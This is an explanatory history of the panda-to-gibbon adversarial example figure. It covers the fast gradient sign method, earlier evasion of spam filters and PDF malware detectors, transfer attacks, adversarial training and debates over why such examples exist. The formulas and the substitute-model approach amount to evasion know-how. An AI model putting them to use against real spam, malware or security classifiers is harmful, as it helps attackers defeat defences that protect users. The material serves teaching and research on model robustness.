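# The panda-to-gibbon image as the standard picture of adversarial examples

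## Image classifiers and adversarial examples before the panda

The panda figure appeared in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which the Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in December 2014. It shows a photograph of a panda, a coloured pattern, and the almost identical photograph that results from adding a faint version of the pattern to the first. The image classifier GoogLeNet labels the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

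The panda-to-gibbon figure became the usual introduction to adversarial examples, and surveys reprint it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses it as its first illustration, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints it next to the formula used to produce it. Earlier work had already produced attacks of this kind and pictures of them, and knowing that work helps a reader tell which parts of the figure were new.

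### From pixels to a confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list. A typical network of the early 2010s received the picture as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, which researchers often scale to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The network multiplies these values by its own numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes them on through further layers of the same sort. The last layer outputs one score per label, usually 1,000 scores for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

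A score can be any number, positive or negative. A final step called the softmax turns the scores z into shares p that sum to 100%:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels become 67%, 24% and 9%. Each label's share is the network's confidence in that label. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in score produces a confidence close to 100%. A label that scores five points above the runner-up gets 99.3% if the other labels score far lower. The shares sum to 100% whatever the picture shows, so a confidence of 99% means that one label scored well above the others on the list. The network may be right less often than 99 times in 100 on similar pictures.

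### Changing the picture instead of the network

To train a network, researchers run labelled photographs through it and measure its error, a number that is large when the correct label gets a small share. They then use the gradient to decide which way to move each parameter. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the error changes when that parameter rises slightly and the others stay fixed.

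The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* illustrates the idea with the score for "banana" in place of the error. If the list's entry for a parameter is −3, raising that parameter by 0.0001 lowers the banana score by about 0.0003. To raise the score for a photograph of a banana, training would therefore lower the parameter slightly. Training adjusts every parameter this way at once and repeats the process over all the images. Backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards through the layers, computes the whole list efficiently.

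Training adjusts the parameters while keeping the image fixed. As the post points out, one can instead keep the parameters fixed and use the same procedure to calculate how the score responds to each pixel value. The result is a gradient with 150,528 entries, one for every number in the picture. Anyone who wants a wrong answer can then change each value slightly in the direction that helps. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up. If the entries have an average size of 0.005, every value moves by 0.01, and the network responds roughly in proportion, the score shifts by about 7.5 points, more than the five-point lead that produced 99.3% above.

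The perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the original image. For example, brightening one pixel by 0.01 and darkening its neighbour by 0.01 is a small perturbation. Epsilon (ε) is the largest change the attacker allows to any single pixel value. With an ε of 0.01, a value of 0.50 can end up anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, as when a researcher downloads a network and computes its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access, as when a spammer can only send messages to a mail provider and watch which ones arrive. Goodfellow (2018) complains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that authors use "black-box" loosely, since some let the attacker send test inputs or know the network's design and others do not. Attackers rarely know nothing. Biggio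 and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, that anyone attacking an image classifier knows its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of photographs it was trained on.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of a face recognition system at the door of a secure building, which an intruder can get past only if it mistakes him for someone with access. An untargeted attacker uses the gradient to increase the error on the true label, while a targeted attacker uses it to reduce the error on the label she wants.

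Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. For example, a photograph that an attacker altered to fool their own network may also fool a company's network, even though the attacker has never seen the company network's internals. Many black-box attacks rely on transfer.

Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper with the ostriches described below, and recalls that it first meant an image with a small perturbation. He now prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker intentionally designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. By that standard, his snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag counts, because he looked for a setting that would defeat the model, which gave the image the single tag "material".

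### Spam filters and infected PDFs

On the wide definition, adversarial examples are at least a decade older than the panda, and the early ones were e-mails. Statistical spam filters weigh the words in a message by how often each occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In August 2003, Graham's *So Far, So Good* described spam designed specifically to get past these filters. He wrote that spammers could do this only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones, and that neither was working, since his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

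Others soon had more success. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded a short advertisement with common English words. With 100 words added, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate mail, though a second filter, CRM114, blocked them all. Lowd and Meek ran a more systematic test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), training two filters on about 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. An attacker without any feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, or 30 if able to send test messages first. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, presumably because spammers were already padding their mail with them.

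A filter of this type is a list of weights, one per word, and a threshold, so the attacker has to find the words with the most helpful weights. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already formalized this in *Adversarial Classification* as a game in which the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage". Their spammer knew everything about the filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek rejected as unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. The same question of how much the attacker knows came up again some ten years later in discussions of white-box attacks.

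Adding noise to images to evade a filter also predates the panda. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2006 and 2007, spammers moved their text into attached pictures, and when filters began to extract the text with character recognition, the spammers covered the pictures with random noise. This noise was clearly visible and resembled the clutter in the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

By 2013 specialists knew that such simple weighted lists, called linear classifiers, were easy to evade, and some hoped that more complicated, nonlinear ones would resist attack. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, attacked it as aggressively as they could, and succeeded with 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli recall reading this result and asking what would happen if somebody designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier from the start. The attacker could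 use the classifier's gradient to find out which features to change.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, described an attack that starts from a malicious file and changes it step by step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's score for "malicious", while staying within a fixed distance of the original. On PDFs, the attack could only add keywords, because removing parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker without access to the classifier did only slightly worse by training a substitute of the same type on 100 files and attacking that. Biggio and Roli count this result as the first demonstration that attacks transfer from one classifier to another.

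Neural networks seemed to hold up much better, but Biggio and colleagues traced this partly to the attack stalling in flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. Adding a term that pulled the file towards typical legitimate ones often let the attack continue.

The same paper shows a handwritten "3" that a linear classifier labels a "7" after 500 steps of the attack, although the result looks only faintly like a 7. The attack could change the 784-pixel image by a total of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. This limit represented the attacker's effort and was not meant to keep people from noticing the change.

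### The ostriches

In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, reported two oddities of networks that recognised objects well, one of which was that an almost imperceptible change to a picture could alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team had been trying to visualise what such networks learn by looking for the smallest change that would alter the label, and had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. Biggio's paper had appeared earlier in 2013, but Goodfellow has an e-mail from 2012 that mentions Szegedy's work, so which group came first depends on what one counts. Goodfellow calls the two discoveries concurrent.

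Szegedy and colleagues set the problem up as follows. Take an image x and choose a wrong label l. Find the perturbation r with the smallest overall size ‖r‖ such that the network assigns l to x + r and every value of x + r still lies between 0 and 1. The last condition keeps the result a valid image, and its name in the optimisation literature, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, is a "box constraint". An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead:

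c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any label other than l, and c sets the balance between them. A standard algorithm, box-constrained L-BFGS, uses the gradient to lower this sum over many steps. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label. The attack is white-box and targeted. It has no ε because it penalises the total change and lets some pixels change more than others.

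Their best-known figure has three columns of images for AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. On the left are varied photographs that the network labels correctly. On the right are the altered versions, which look the same to the eye but are all labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The middle column shows the difference between the two, magnified ten times and shifted so that unchanged pixels appear mid-grey. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. According to the caption, the examples were chosen at random, with no selection afterwards. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. The figure does not give the network's confidence in its labels.

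*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* is dated 13 November 2014, a month before the panda image. It discusses the result under the heading "The Learned Classifier Isn't Perceptually Continuous" and quotes both the ostrich label and the remark about random choice.

Two further experiments in the paper used small images of handwritten digits. The first compared adversarial perturbations with random noise and showed that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. With noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, a network still got 51% of them right, whereas adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

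Szegedy and colleagues also measured transfer, meaning how often examples made to fool one classifier fool others, and the results were uneven. Digits altered so that one classifier got all of them wrong caused other classifiers to make errors between 2% and 87% of the time. In another test, they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. Examples made for the first network caused 5.9% errors on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. The error rate reached 43% only when they enlarged the perturbations by more than half. Examples did transfer across training sets, but the effect was weak at the smallest strengths. The ostrich figure offers no evidence about transfer, since all its labels come from the network under attack.

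They suggested that adversarial images exist because there are pockets of images so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every ordinary image. They said they did not know how common these pockets were. They had also begun to train networks on adversarial examples, with encouraging results on digits, but each example required its own L-BFGS search. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote a year later that the amount of computation this took had kept the idea from being practical.

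## The original figure of December 2014, panel by panel

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image in a single step, a year after Szegedy and colleagues had needed a long search for each of their ostrich images. They laid the figure out as a sum, in which a photograph plus .007 times a coloured pattern equals a photograph with a different label. They presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2015.

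### The photograph, the pattern and the result

GoogLeNet labels the photograph on the left "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The middle panel is a square of brightly coloured specks, which the network on its own labels "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. The panel on the right looks the same as the one on the left, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The middle panel shows the pattern at full strength. It contains a +1 or a −1 for each pixel's red, green and blue values, meaning "raise" or "lower", so a pure red speck means raising red and lowering green and blue. The ".007 ×" in front of the pattern means that the change to the photograph was only .007 times as strong, too faint to leave visible specks on the panda on the right. The printed pattern therefore exaggerates the change about 143 times.

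The confidences also give a rough minimum for how much the network's scores changed. Before the change to the image, "gibbon" had at most 42.3%, so the score for "panda" was higher by at least 0.3 points, the natural logarithm of 57.7/42.3. Afterwards, "panda" had at most 0.7%, so the score for "gibbon" was higher by at least 5 points. The gap between the two scores therefore shifted by at least 5.3 points, although no pixel value changed by more than .007.

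### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the perturbation, η, with this formula:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the photograph, as a list of pixel values.
- y is its correct label, "panda".
- θ stands for the network's parameters.
- J(θ, x, y) is the network's error on the photograph.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient of that error, with one entry per pixel value.
- sign replaces every positive entry with +1 and every negative one with −1. An entry of exactly zero stays zero.
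- ε is the size of the step, .007 in the figure.

The adversarial example is x + η. Suppose a picture had only three values, with gradient entries of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.05. The signs of these entries are +1, −1 and +1, so the first and third values go up by .007 and the second goes down by the same amount. If the error changes linearly, it rises by .007 × (0.8 + 0.002 + 0.05), or about .006.

The second value contributes almost nothing to that total, but the method changes it as much as the first because ε limits each value separately. Changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another, so it is best to move every value by the full amount in whichever direction helps. *Adversarial Examples*, the 2017 survey, describes a later variant that drops the sign and adds the raw gradient, which can change some parts of the picture much more than others.

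Goodfellow and colleagues called their recipe the "fast gradient sign method", or FGSM. It is fast because it needs only one backpropagation pass.

The attack in the figure is untargeted. The only label in the formula is the correct one, and the step moves the picture away from it without aiming anywhere else. To aim at "gibbon", an attacker would put that label in place of y and subtract the step, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* shows:

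x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

Here t is the label the attacker wants. Both versions are white-box attacks because computing this gradient requires the parameters θ. Lecture slides from the University of Southern California describe the panda attack as white-box and "undirected".

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the figure to support their argument that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had previously mostly blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

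They started with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the unit's output for the altered picture is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker can make the last term as large as possible, while keeping every entry of η between −ε and ε, by setting η = ε sign(w). This is the FGSM step for a linear model. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output then grows by εmn, so the change increases with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed.

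For GoogLeNet, n is 150,528, going by the input size in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). If the average weight is .01, each value contributes .007 × .01 = .00007 to the output, and all of them together contribute about 10.5, roughly twice the smallest shift that the figure's confidences allow.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by .007. About half of the contributions are then positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. If the weights are all about the same size, the remainder is typically √150,528, or about 388, times a single contribution, which comes to .03. Each value moves as far as before, but the effect is 388 times smaller. To shift the output by 10.5, each random change would have to be about 2.7, which is more than the whole distance from dark to bright on a scale from 0 to 1.

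This is why "noise" is a poor name for the pattern. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology journal article that reprints the figure, describes the middle panel as "carefully constructed noise", and "carefully constructed" is the important part. People see no meaningful structure in the pattern, but every speck depends on the network's parameters. A slide in Goodfellow's *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016) reads "Adversarial examples are not noise".

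The argument so far concerns a single linear unit, while GoogLeNet has many layers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers deliberately build modern networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. GoogLeNet uses these units in all its convolutions, the layers that scan the picture for local patterns. As long as a change to the picture is too small to switch any unit on or off, the output of these layers changes in proportion to it. If the whole network is close enough to linear, a step designed for a linear model should also fool it, as happens in the panda figure.

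### Error rates that the figure omits

A single panda image cannot show how often the method works. The paper gives those rates for two collections of much smaller pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories).

| Network | Pictures | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | .25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
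| Maxout network | MNIST | .25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | .1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier is a linear model whose outputs pass through a softmax. A maxout network has hidden layers in which each unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest.

These rates do not apply to changes as small as the panda's. On MNIST, an ε of .25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size by arguing that a pixel in these images means either "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. The ε for CIFAR-10 is hard to compare with the panda's or MNIST's because they had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

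The paper gives no error rate for ImageNet, the image collection used for the panda example. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a later test by Kurakin and colleagues, in which FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels out of 255. Those rates include pictures the network would have misclassified anyway. So the method usually works on photographs, but about a third are still labelled correctly, even with changes much larger than the panda's.

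Goodfellow and colleagues also took a handwritten 4, added the FGSM pattern at many strengths, and plotted the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores formed straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of strengths. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial images occur in tiny scattered pockets, at least for that network.

There was also evidence against two other explanations. One was that individual networks have quirks that would average out in a group, but a group of twelve networks still got 91.1% of the digits wrong when the attack targeted the whole group. The other was that a network would resist if it learned what real digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, but a network of that sort had an error rate of 97.5%.

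A strongly nonlinear model, the radial basis function (RBF) network, behaved differently. Each of its units responds only to inputs close to a stored example. The attack made the network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the team had trouble training deeper versions.

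### Training on the altered digits

Since FGSM is so cheap, a developer can make fresh adversarial examples at every step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of two errors, one for the original digit and one for its altered version with the same correct label:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

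Training with random changes had no comparable effect. When the team trained the network on digits with each pixel moved up or down by ε at random, it still got 86.2% of the adversarial digits wrong. When they drew each change from between −ε and ε instead, the error rate was 90.4%. That fits the arithmetic above, since random changes mostly cancel and rarely give the network a hard case to learn from.

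Adversarial training also slightly reduced the test error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained the same way averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network had done worse than the smaller one, at 1.14%.

The drop to 17.9% overstates how safe the network had become, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. *Adversarial Examples* reports a later finding that networks trained this way resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones because of "gradient masking": the gradient at the original picture becomes a poor guide to which changes will fool the network, so a single step along it fails even though other small changes would work. The 2014 results may show a slight sign of this. Digits altered to fool the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than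 the 17.9% from digits altered to fool the trained network itself. The gap is small and could have other causes.

### How the linear explanation has fared

Goodfellow repeated the explanation in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a 2015 article that lists extreme nonlinearity among the "myths" about adversarial examples. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner remarked in passing in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the linearity hypothesis "appears to be true". The same month, Tanay and Griffin called the argument unconvincing in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and raised three objections.

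First, the change in a unit's output grows with the number of inputs, but so does the output itself, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, once on the usual images of 28 by 28 pixels and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. The second classifier had 51 times as many inputs. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took an average change per pixel of about .16. If dimension were the problem, much smaller changes to each pixel should have fooled the second one.

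This is a good objection to the formula εmn, and it also applies to the worked example above. A shift of 10.5 matters only if one label leads another by less than that, and the average weight of .01 was an assumption. A network with more inputs may learn smaller weights. The experiment is less conclusive, because enlarging a digit adds little information, whereas a detailed photograph contains more.

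Their second objection was that a linear classifier can have 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. They made 100-by-100-pixel images in which the left half was random and the right half was all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and to weigh every pixel on the right about equally. The only way to change its answer was to turn the right half from black through grey to white, which anyone would notice.

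The third objection was that the paper's digits and its panda look like different phenomena. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7. The panda's perturbation is invisible at its actual strength and looks like random specks when magnified. Showing that the first kind fools a linear model does little to explain why the second fools GoogLeNet.

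Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary between two classes can lie very close to the data because it is tilted. A wall between two groups of coins on a table can stand upright or lean so far over one group that it almost touches the coins. Both positions separate the coins on the table equally well, but a coin under the leaning wall needs to rise only slightly to pass through it. Similarly, real photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and a classifier's boundary can separate them correctly while passing very close to them in a direction in which they hardly vary.

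In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions, straightened the boundary and removed the worst adversarial examples. It is less clear that this works for deep networks, because Goodfellow had already reported that weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, did not solve the problem.

The dispute over the linear explanation remains unresolved. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists several experiments that favour linearity but concludes that no explanation is universally accepted. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) places boundary tilting closer to the original suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues than to the linear account. The success of FGSM shows that networks respond nearly linearly to small changes in many pictures, but this seems not to hold for larger changes. In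 the ImageNet test by Kurakin and colleagues, a 16-fold increase in ε moved the error rate by only about six percentage points, whereas in a linear model the effect of the step would also have grown 16-fold. Nor does linearity explain why images that the network mislabels should lie so close to a photograph of a panda.

### Can an image file hold the change?

Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. In the figure's caption, Goodfellow and colleagues equate their ε of .007 with the smallest bit of such an image, after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. They argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences smaller than one level, because a camera or a file discards them. Tanay and Griffin considered this a reasonable but arbitrary definition of a small change, since it doesn't account for how many pixels change.

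Goodfellow went further than the caption in 2015, writing that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers the network receives and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues including Goodfellow, also states that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation because it is smaller than 1/255 of the range of pixel values.

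Whether this is right depends on the scale of the network's inputs. If they run from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, or about .0039, and a change of .007 is nearly two levels, which a file could easily record. If they run from −1 to 1, one level is 2/255, or about .0078, and the change is 0.89 of a level.

The second scale, from −1 to 1, fits the caption and the 2018 statement better and is common for later networks of the same family. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found it in one widely used version of Inception-v3, though another version used −0.5 to 0.5 (*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*). OpenVINO's *Converting TensorFlow Slim Image Classification Model Library Models* quotes code that rescales pictures to between −1 and 1 for Inception models in general. The original GoogLeNet paper mentions only subtracting the mean, so the range of −1 to 1 is an assumption here.

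On that assumption, the attack changes a pixel value of 100 to 100.89 or 99.11, and saving the picture converts the result back to a whole number. *DMS* (2024), a paper on how attacks weaken when software saves the image, lists three common ways to do this conversion.

| Conversion | 100.89 becomes | 99.11 becomes | What the file keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest whole number | 101 | 99 | Every change, enlarged to a full level |
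| Drop the decimals | 100 | 99 | Only the downward changes |
| Round up | 101 | 100 | Only the upward changes |

Elsayed and colleagues were therefore right that the file cannot hold a change of exactly 0.89 of a level, but with ordinary rounding it holds a slightly larger change in the same direction. Neill Patterson's 2015 course slides, also titled *Adversarial Examples*, explain ε in much the same way, as just under one bit of distortion, though they misprint it as 0.07. According to Goodfellow's 2015 statement, the picture should be unchanged, but none of the three conversions leaves it so. It would stay unchanged if the software dropped the decimals from the change before adding it, or if the input scale was wider than assumed here. Goodfellow made the image and was in a position to know, but the published descriptions do not establish how it stayed unchanged.

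Rounding weakens some attacks much more than others. Bu and colleagues ran 20 attack programs and checked how many of the adversarial examples still worked once rounded to valid images. The success rate of one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks fell from 100% to 10%, and that of the L-BFGS attack fell from 100% to 77%. FGSM's rate on digits fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%, and it didn't fall at all when they chose an ε equal to a whole number of levels. Carlini and Wagner round their images before reporting results, and they fooled Inception-v3 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. So an image file can hold an attack about as faint as the panda's, even if the published panda does not contain one.

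Comparing the printed panels cannot confirm that the attack worked, so the evidence for it is the pair of confidences printed underneath. If Goodfellow's account is right, the left and right panels contain the same 8-bit picture. GoogLeNet would then label a copy of the right-hand panel "panda", because the change existed only in the numbers that the researchers fed to the network. If the software rounded to the nearest level instead, the panels differ by one level out of 255 in almost every value, and resizing or compressing the figure for a web page or a slide could easily change the values by more than that.

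## Talks, blog posts and lecture slides from 2015 on

Goodfellow was among the first to reuse the panda example. In a 2015 article for KDnuggets, a news site for data scientists, he put the panda near the top, wrote that such mistakes "have captured the public imagination", and corrected eight misconceptions that he said had spread in the excitement. The site's editor, Gregory Piatetsky, had asked him for the article because he thought Goodfellow's discussion with other commenters, under a KDnuggets post by Zachary Lipton on the flaws of deep learning, was too good to leave in the comments.

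### Eight myths and what became of them

| Myth | Goodfellow's reply in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples do not matter because they do not occur in practice | They rarely arise by accident, but spammers make them, and training on them improves accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods | His team had fooled every type of model it tested |
| The cause is extreme nonlinearity | Deep networks behave too linearly |
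| Adversarial examples are rare and sit in small pockets | Most arbitrary inputs get a wrong label; one network labelled about 70% of random noise images "horse" |
| The best defence is to detect them and refuse to answer | A spammer still gains something from a refusal, and people show that correct answers are possible |
| An attacker needs access to the model | Examples made for one model also fool others |
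| Standard regularisation would solve the problem | Several techniques had failed, including averaging models and training with noise |
| Nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes | It does not make the same ones, or these images would be optical illusions for us |

Lecturers took up the reply that other methods are vulnerable too. Goodfellow's 2016 Berkeley slides list six kinds of model that adversarial examples fool, from linear models to nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar stored example. Louppe's *Adversarial attacks and defenses* lists the same six in the same order. O'Reilly's *Adversarial Examples, Part II* (2022), a lecture at Northwestern University, includes a question-and-answer session built around three of the myths: that adversarial examples are rare, that they affect only neural networks, and that the attacker needs white-box access.

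The reply about access also spread widely, usually without numbers. Goodfellow gave some in *Adversarial Examples*, his slides for a summer school in Montreal in August 2015. Examples made for a maxout network caused a 99.4% error rate on a network of rectified linear units, and the two networks agreed on the wrong label 85% of the time. On a shallow RBF network the error rate was 36.8%. Examples made for a neural network caused a 25.3% error rate on a nearest-neighbour classifier. So an attacker without access to the model may succeed nearly always or about a quarter of the time, depending on the model.

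The argument against refusing to answer spread less widely. Louppe and O'Reilly both leave it out, perhaps because the panda picture does not illustrate it.

Later work has weakened two of the replies. The first is that training on adversarial examples makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow had good evidence for this from handwritten digits, but in his 2018 keynote he said that the strongest recent defences tend to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. He compared an undefended ImageNet network with one that used adversarial logit pairing, the best defence at the time. The defended network was the better choice only if attackers supplied more than about 7.1% of the pictures. In his 2021 Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples*, Sergey Levine also warns students that adversarial training usually reduces overall accuracy.

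In 2018 Goodfellow, Elsayed and colleagues reported adversarial images that fool people who see them only briefly. Sohl-Dickstein opened a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, by saying that such images transfer to the human brain. Levine lists "your brain" among the learned models that they affect.

### Karpathy's goldfish

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, posted *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* on 30 March 2015, three months after the panda paper. He begins with the panda and explains that almost imperceptible changes to a picture can make a network assign it "any other class of choice", for example "gibbon". Targeted attacks can do this, but giving this explanation next to the panda figure suggests that somebody chose the gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues had only moved the picture away from "panda".

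Karpathy wrote that the most important point of his post was that the weakness is not specific to images or to deep learning. To demonstrate this, he trained a plain linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Such a classifier has one list of weights per label, with one weight for each value in the picture, so he could display each list as a small picture. He made the classifier label a photograph "goldfish" by adding a faint copy of the goldfish weights to the image. He didn't need backpropagation, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights.

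He also worked through an example small enough to check by hand. The input has ten numbers, each weight is +1 or −1, and the score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Moving every number by 0.5 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 5, to 2, and the probability to 88%. A step of 0.5 is not small for inputs between −4 and 5, but a picture has thousands of values, so each can change by much less.

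Karpathy concedes an obvious weakness of the ImageNet demonstration in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. His best linear classifier put only about 3% of photographs in the right category, and fooling a model that is nearly always wrong is less surprising. He also found that strong regularisation made the classifier harder to fool and the altered pictures noticeably different from the originals, but reduced accuracy to 1.6%. With very weak regularisation, the classifier gave wrong labels with 100% confidence to pictures that looked unchanged. He was unsure whether this would carry over to deeper models.

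### Evans's vulture

In December 2015 Julia Evans published *Neural networks are magical* in Code Words, the Recurse Center's quarterly. She announced it on her blog as *how to trick a neural network into thinking a panda is a vulture*. Evans worked in machine learning but knew little about neural networks. She had read the panda paper and wanted to repeat the trick on her three-year-old laptop.

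She began with a black image, which GoogLeNet labeled "velvet" with 27% confidence and "paper towel" with 4%. One faint step along the gradient for "paper towel" raised that label to 16%, and ten smaller steps raised it further. She then used the same method to turn a panda into a "vulture", which took 100 steps. Partway through, the network labeled the image "ostrich".

This attack differed from the one in the figure because Evans picked the target and took many steps towards it. Later in the article she tried the one-step method with the sign of the gradient, and the network labelled the panda a weasel. She used a trained copy of GoogLeNet from a Berkeley laboratory, which recognised the panda in her unaltered photograph with 99.57% confidence, compared with 57.7% in the original figure. Evans confirmed that an outsider could make the method work, but she did not reproduce the gibbon result.

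She was puzzled when adding the pattern lowered the error and made the picture more of a panda, because she had expected the opposite. The reason is in the article's printed code, which computes the gradient of the label's confidence. The error is the negative logarithm of that confidence, so it falls when the confidence rises. She therefore had to subtract the pattern to move the picture away from "panda".

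She also reported trying to get a photograph of a dog labeled as a tennis ball, but the label changed only to other kinds of dog. Jeff Dean, who worked on neural networks at Google, suggested to her that the training photographs included far more dogs than pandas, so the network had learned dogs better. Neither of them tested this. Szegedy and colleagues had succeeded with every image they tried, using a more thorough search, so her failure may reflect the limits of her method more than any strength of the network. Still, it shows that a few steps are not always enough to produce a chosen label.

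Evans retold the experiment in a keynote at PyData Berlin in May 2016, and her *Notes from my PyData Berlin keynote* (2016) refer readers to Karpathy for the technique. The second part of the talk was about the dangers of "black box" models, meaning models whose decisions people cannot interpret. This use of the term is unrelated to black-box attacks.

A vulture also appears in Neill Patterson's Toronto course slides, *Adversarial Examples*. Patterson first shows a panda becoming a vulture to illustrate changing pixels instead of weights, and then shows the familiar sum, with "panda" at 58% and "gibbon" at 99%. Patterson and Evans do not credit each other, so the shared bird may be a coincidence. Patterson is unusually careful about the aim of the attack, telling students to move away from the correct label instead of towards a particular wrong one. "Vulture", "house" and "truck" are given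 as examples of labels the picture might end up with.

### The panda in Goodfellow's own lectures

Goodfellow gave a talk called "Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training" at least five times: in London on 19 September 2016, at Berkeley on 5 October, at a NIPS workshop that year, at Stanford's security seminar in January 2017 and in a Stanford course on 30 May. Many of the lecturers below took their material from it.

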